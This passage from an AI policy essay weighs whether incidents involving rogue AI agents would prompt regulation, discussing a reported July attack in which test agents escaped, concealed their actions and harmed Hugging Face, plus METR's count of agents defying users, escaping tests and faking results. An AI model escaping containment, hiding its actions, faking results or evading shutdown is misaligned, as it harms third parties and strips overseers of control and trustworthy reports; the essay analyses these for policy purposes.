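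So far, clear blame has led to enforcement rather than reform. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing OpenAI under the state's existing laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. His complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, making the attack "entirely foreseeable." This is a clear example of the carelessness story, though OpenAI may still defeat it in court. The complaint also accuses the company of withholding details of the full range of incidents.

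A court could order OpenAI to pay penalties and change how it tests models but, as in the private lawsuit, the order would bind only OpenAI. The hospital case might also begin with an attorney general's lawsuit, since an attorney general can sue the day after a disaster and doesn't need a Senate majority.

### How the features combine

The ranking of these cases depends partly on whether strong features can make up for weak ones. The totals in the next table count each "yes" as 1, each "partly" as 0.5 and each "no" as 0.

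| Case | Reform it would most favour | Weakest rating | Total out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Liability, perhaps licensing | Yes | 5 |
| Hugging Face break-in | Reporting duties and outside audits | No | 3 |
| Petty theft | Reporting duties | Partly | 2.5 |
| Ownerless agents | None at first | No | 1 |

If every feature must be fully present, only the hospital case qualifies. If features need only be partly present, petty theft also qualifies, but the Hugging Face break-in does not because it had no identifiable victims. If strong features can make up for missing ones, the break-in ranks above petty theft, because OpenAI's admission and the event's novelty outweigh the lack of identifiable victims.

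The gap between those two is small, and counting victims twice would tie them at 3, so their order deserves little weight. The hospital case ranks first under all of these rules, and the ownerless case never ranks above any other.

A workable proposal and someone within reach of the law seem close to essential for reform, while the other features improve the odds. Reform probably doesn't need every feature, since California passed SB 53 without any victims or disaster, and Three Mile Island brought new rules without visible damage. But simply adding up the features would be misleading, because a very sad story can't fully make up for having nobody to regulate, and a high score doesn't help if opponents can block the vote. On this view, an outbreak of an AI with no owner could still bring reform, because legislators can regulate cloud companies whether or not they are to blame.

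### Should anyone rely on a warning shot?

The LessWrong essay concludes that there may never be a warning shot that brings an adequate response, so governments and campaigners should act now. COVID-19, its most familiar example, caused 15 to 35 million excess deaths by the essay's figures. Governments have since done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment or clean the air in buildings, even though specialists consider such measures ordinary and uncontroversial.

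Two of their criteria are also in tension. An outbreak has to happen early enough that people can still stop the next one, but do enough harm to shock them. Agents that can shut down a hospital network for nine days may already be hard to remove. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Aguirre likewise says that people "can't unplug" agents once they run on others' hardware.

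Some evidence also suggests that shocking events don't persuade sceptics. In a forecasting study led by Philip Tetlock's group, sceptics put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe at 0.1%. They said they would raise it to 1% if evaluators found that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but only to 0.25% after a series of disasters that killed 100,000 people or did over $10 billion in damage. They were predicting their own reactions, and people may react differently to real deaths. More importantly, someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still want a law to prevent disasters that kill 100,000 people.

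The pessimistic position is weak as a forecast of reform mainly because reporting duties and liability rules need far less agreement than a halt to AI development. Pessimists may well be right that no single incident will persuade governments to order a halt.

Other people hope that small incidents will build the ability to respond. Nuclear safety is the best example, though nobody in 1979 had planned the steps that followed that year's accident at Three Mile Island. In 1982, the International Atomic Energy Agency began sending expert teams to review plants whose governments invited them. After Chernobyl, operators around the world formed an association that copied the methods of the American industry's inspection institute.

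Something similar may have begun with AI. The testing group METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let outsiders lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models and study their training data. In October the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence. Hashim and colleagues report that it has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The deadline doesn't count as reform unless a legislature or regulator makes it binding, but auditors who already know the companies' systems would be useful after an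 outbreak.

AI may advance too quickly for reform to keep up. Reactors changed very little in the seven years between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but if Amodei's estimate is even roughly right, AI developers and governments may have only months to learn from one incident before a worse one becomes possible. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar escapes as agents improve.

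A more modest argument is that people should prepare for ambiguous incidents, since most will be ambiguous, as the July attack was. OpenAI called it a warning shot "for us and for the world". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on one of OpenAI's own advisory councils, called the incident negligence. People who accept different accounts could all support better monitoring, but they might draw opposite conclusions about how dangerous the models are.

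Agreeing beforehand on what counts as serious could reduce that argument. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues have since proposed a scale from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, where control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work. The July attack shows how hard it is to write such a scale. It began in a test, which suggests level 1, for behaviour seen only in research or controlled evaluations. But the agents hid what they were doing and harmed another company, and both concealment and measurable harm belong to level 4. A government that had tied its emergency powers to the scale would have had to choose between the two levels while the attack was under way.

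Preparing for a warning shot has risks. Campaigners who expect one may exaggerate weak evidence, and the public will listen less each time they do. Someone might even be tempted to provoke an incident. Publishing the thresholds in advance makes exaggeration easier to spot, but it does little to stop someone willing to cause harm to make a point.

Preparation would matter more for petty theft and ownerless agents than for the hospital case, where families, reporters and lawyers would force the subject onto the agenda anyway. An office could start counting rogue agents now, cloud companies could agree how long to keep their records, and the Commerce Department could update its 2024 proposal to cover domestic customers. They could take these steps before anyone decides whether July's attack was a true warning or a badly run test.
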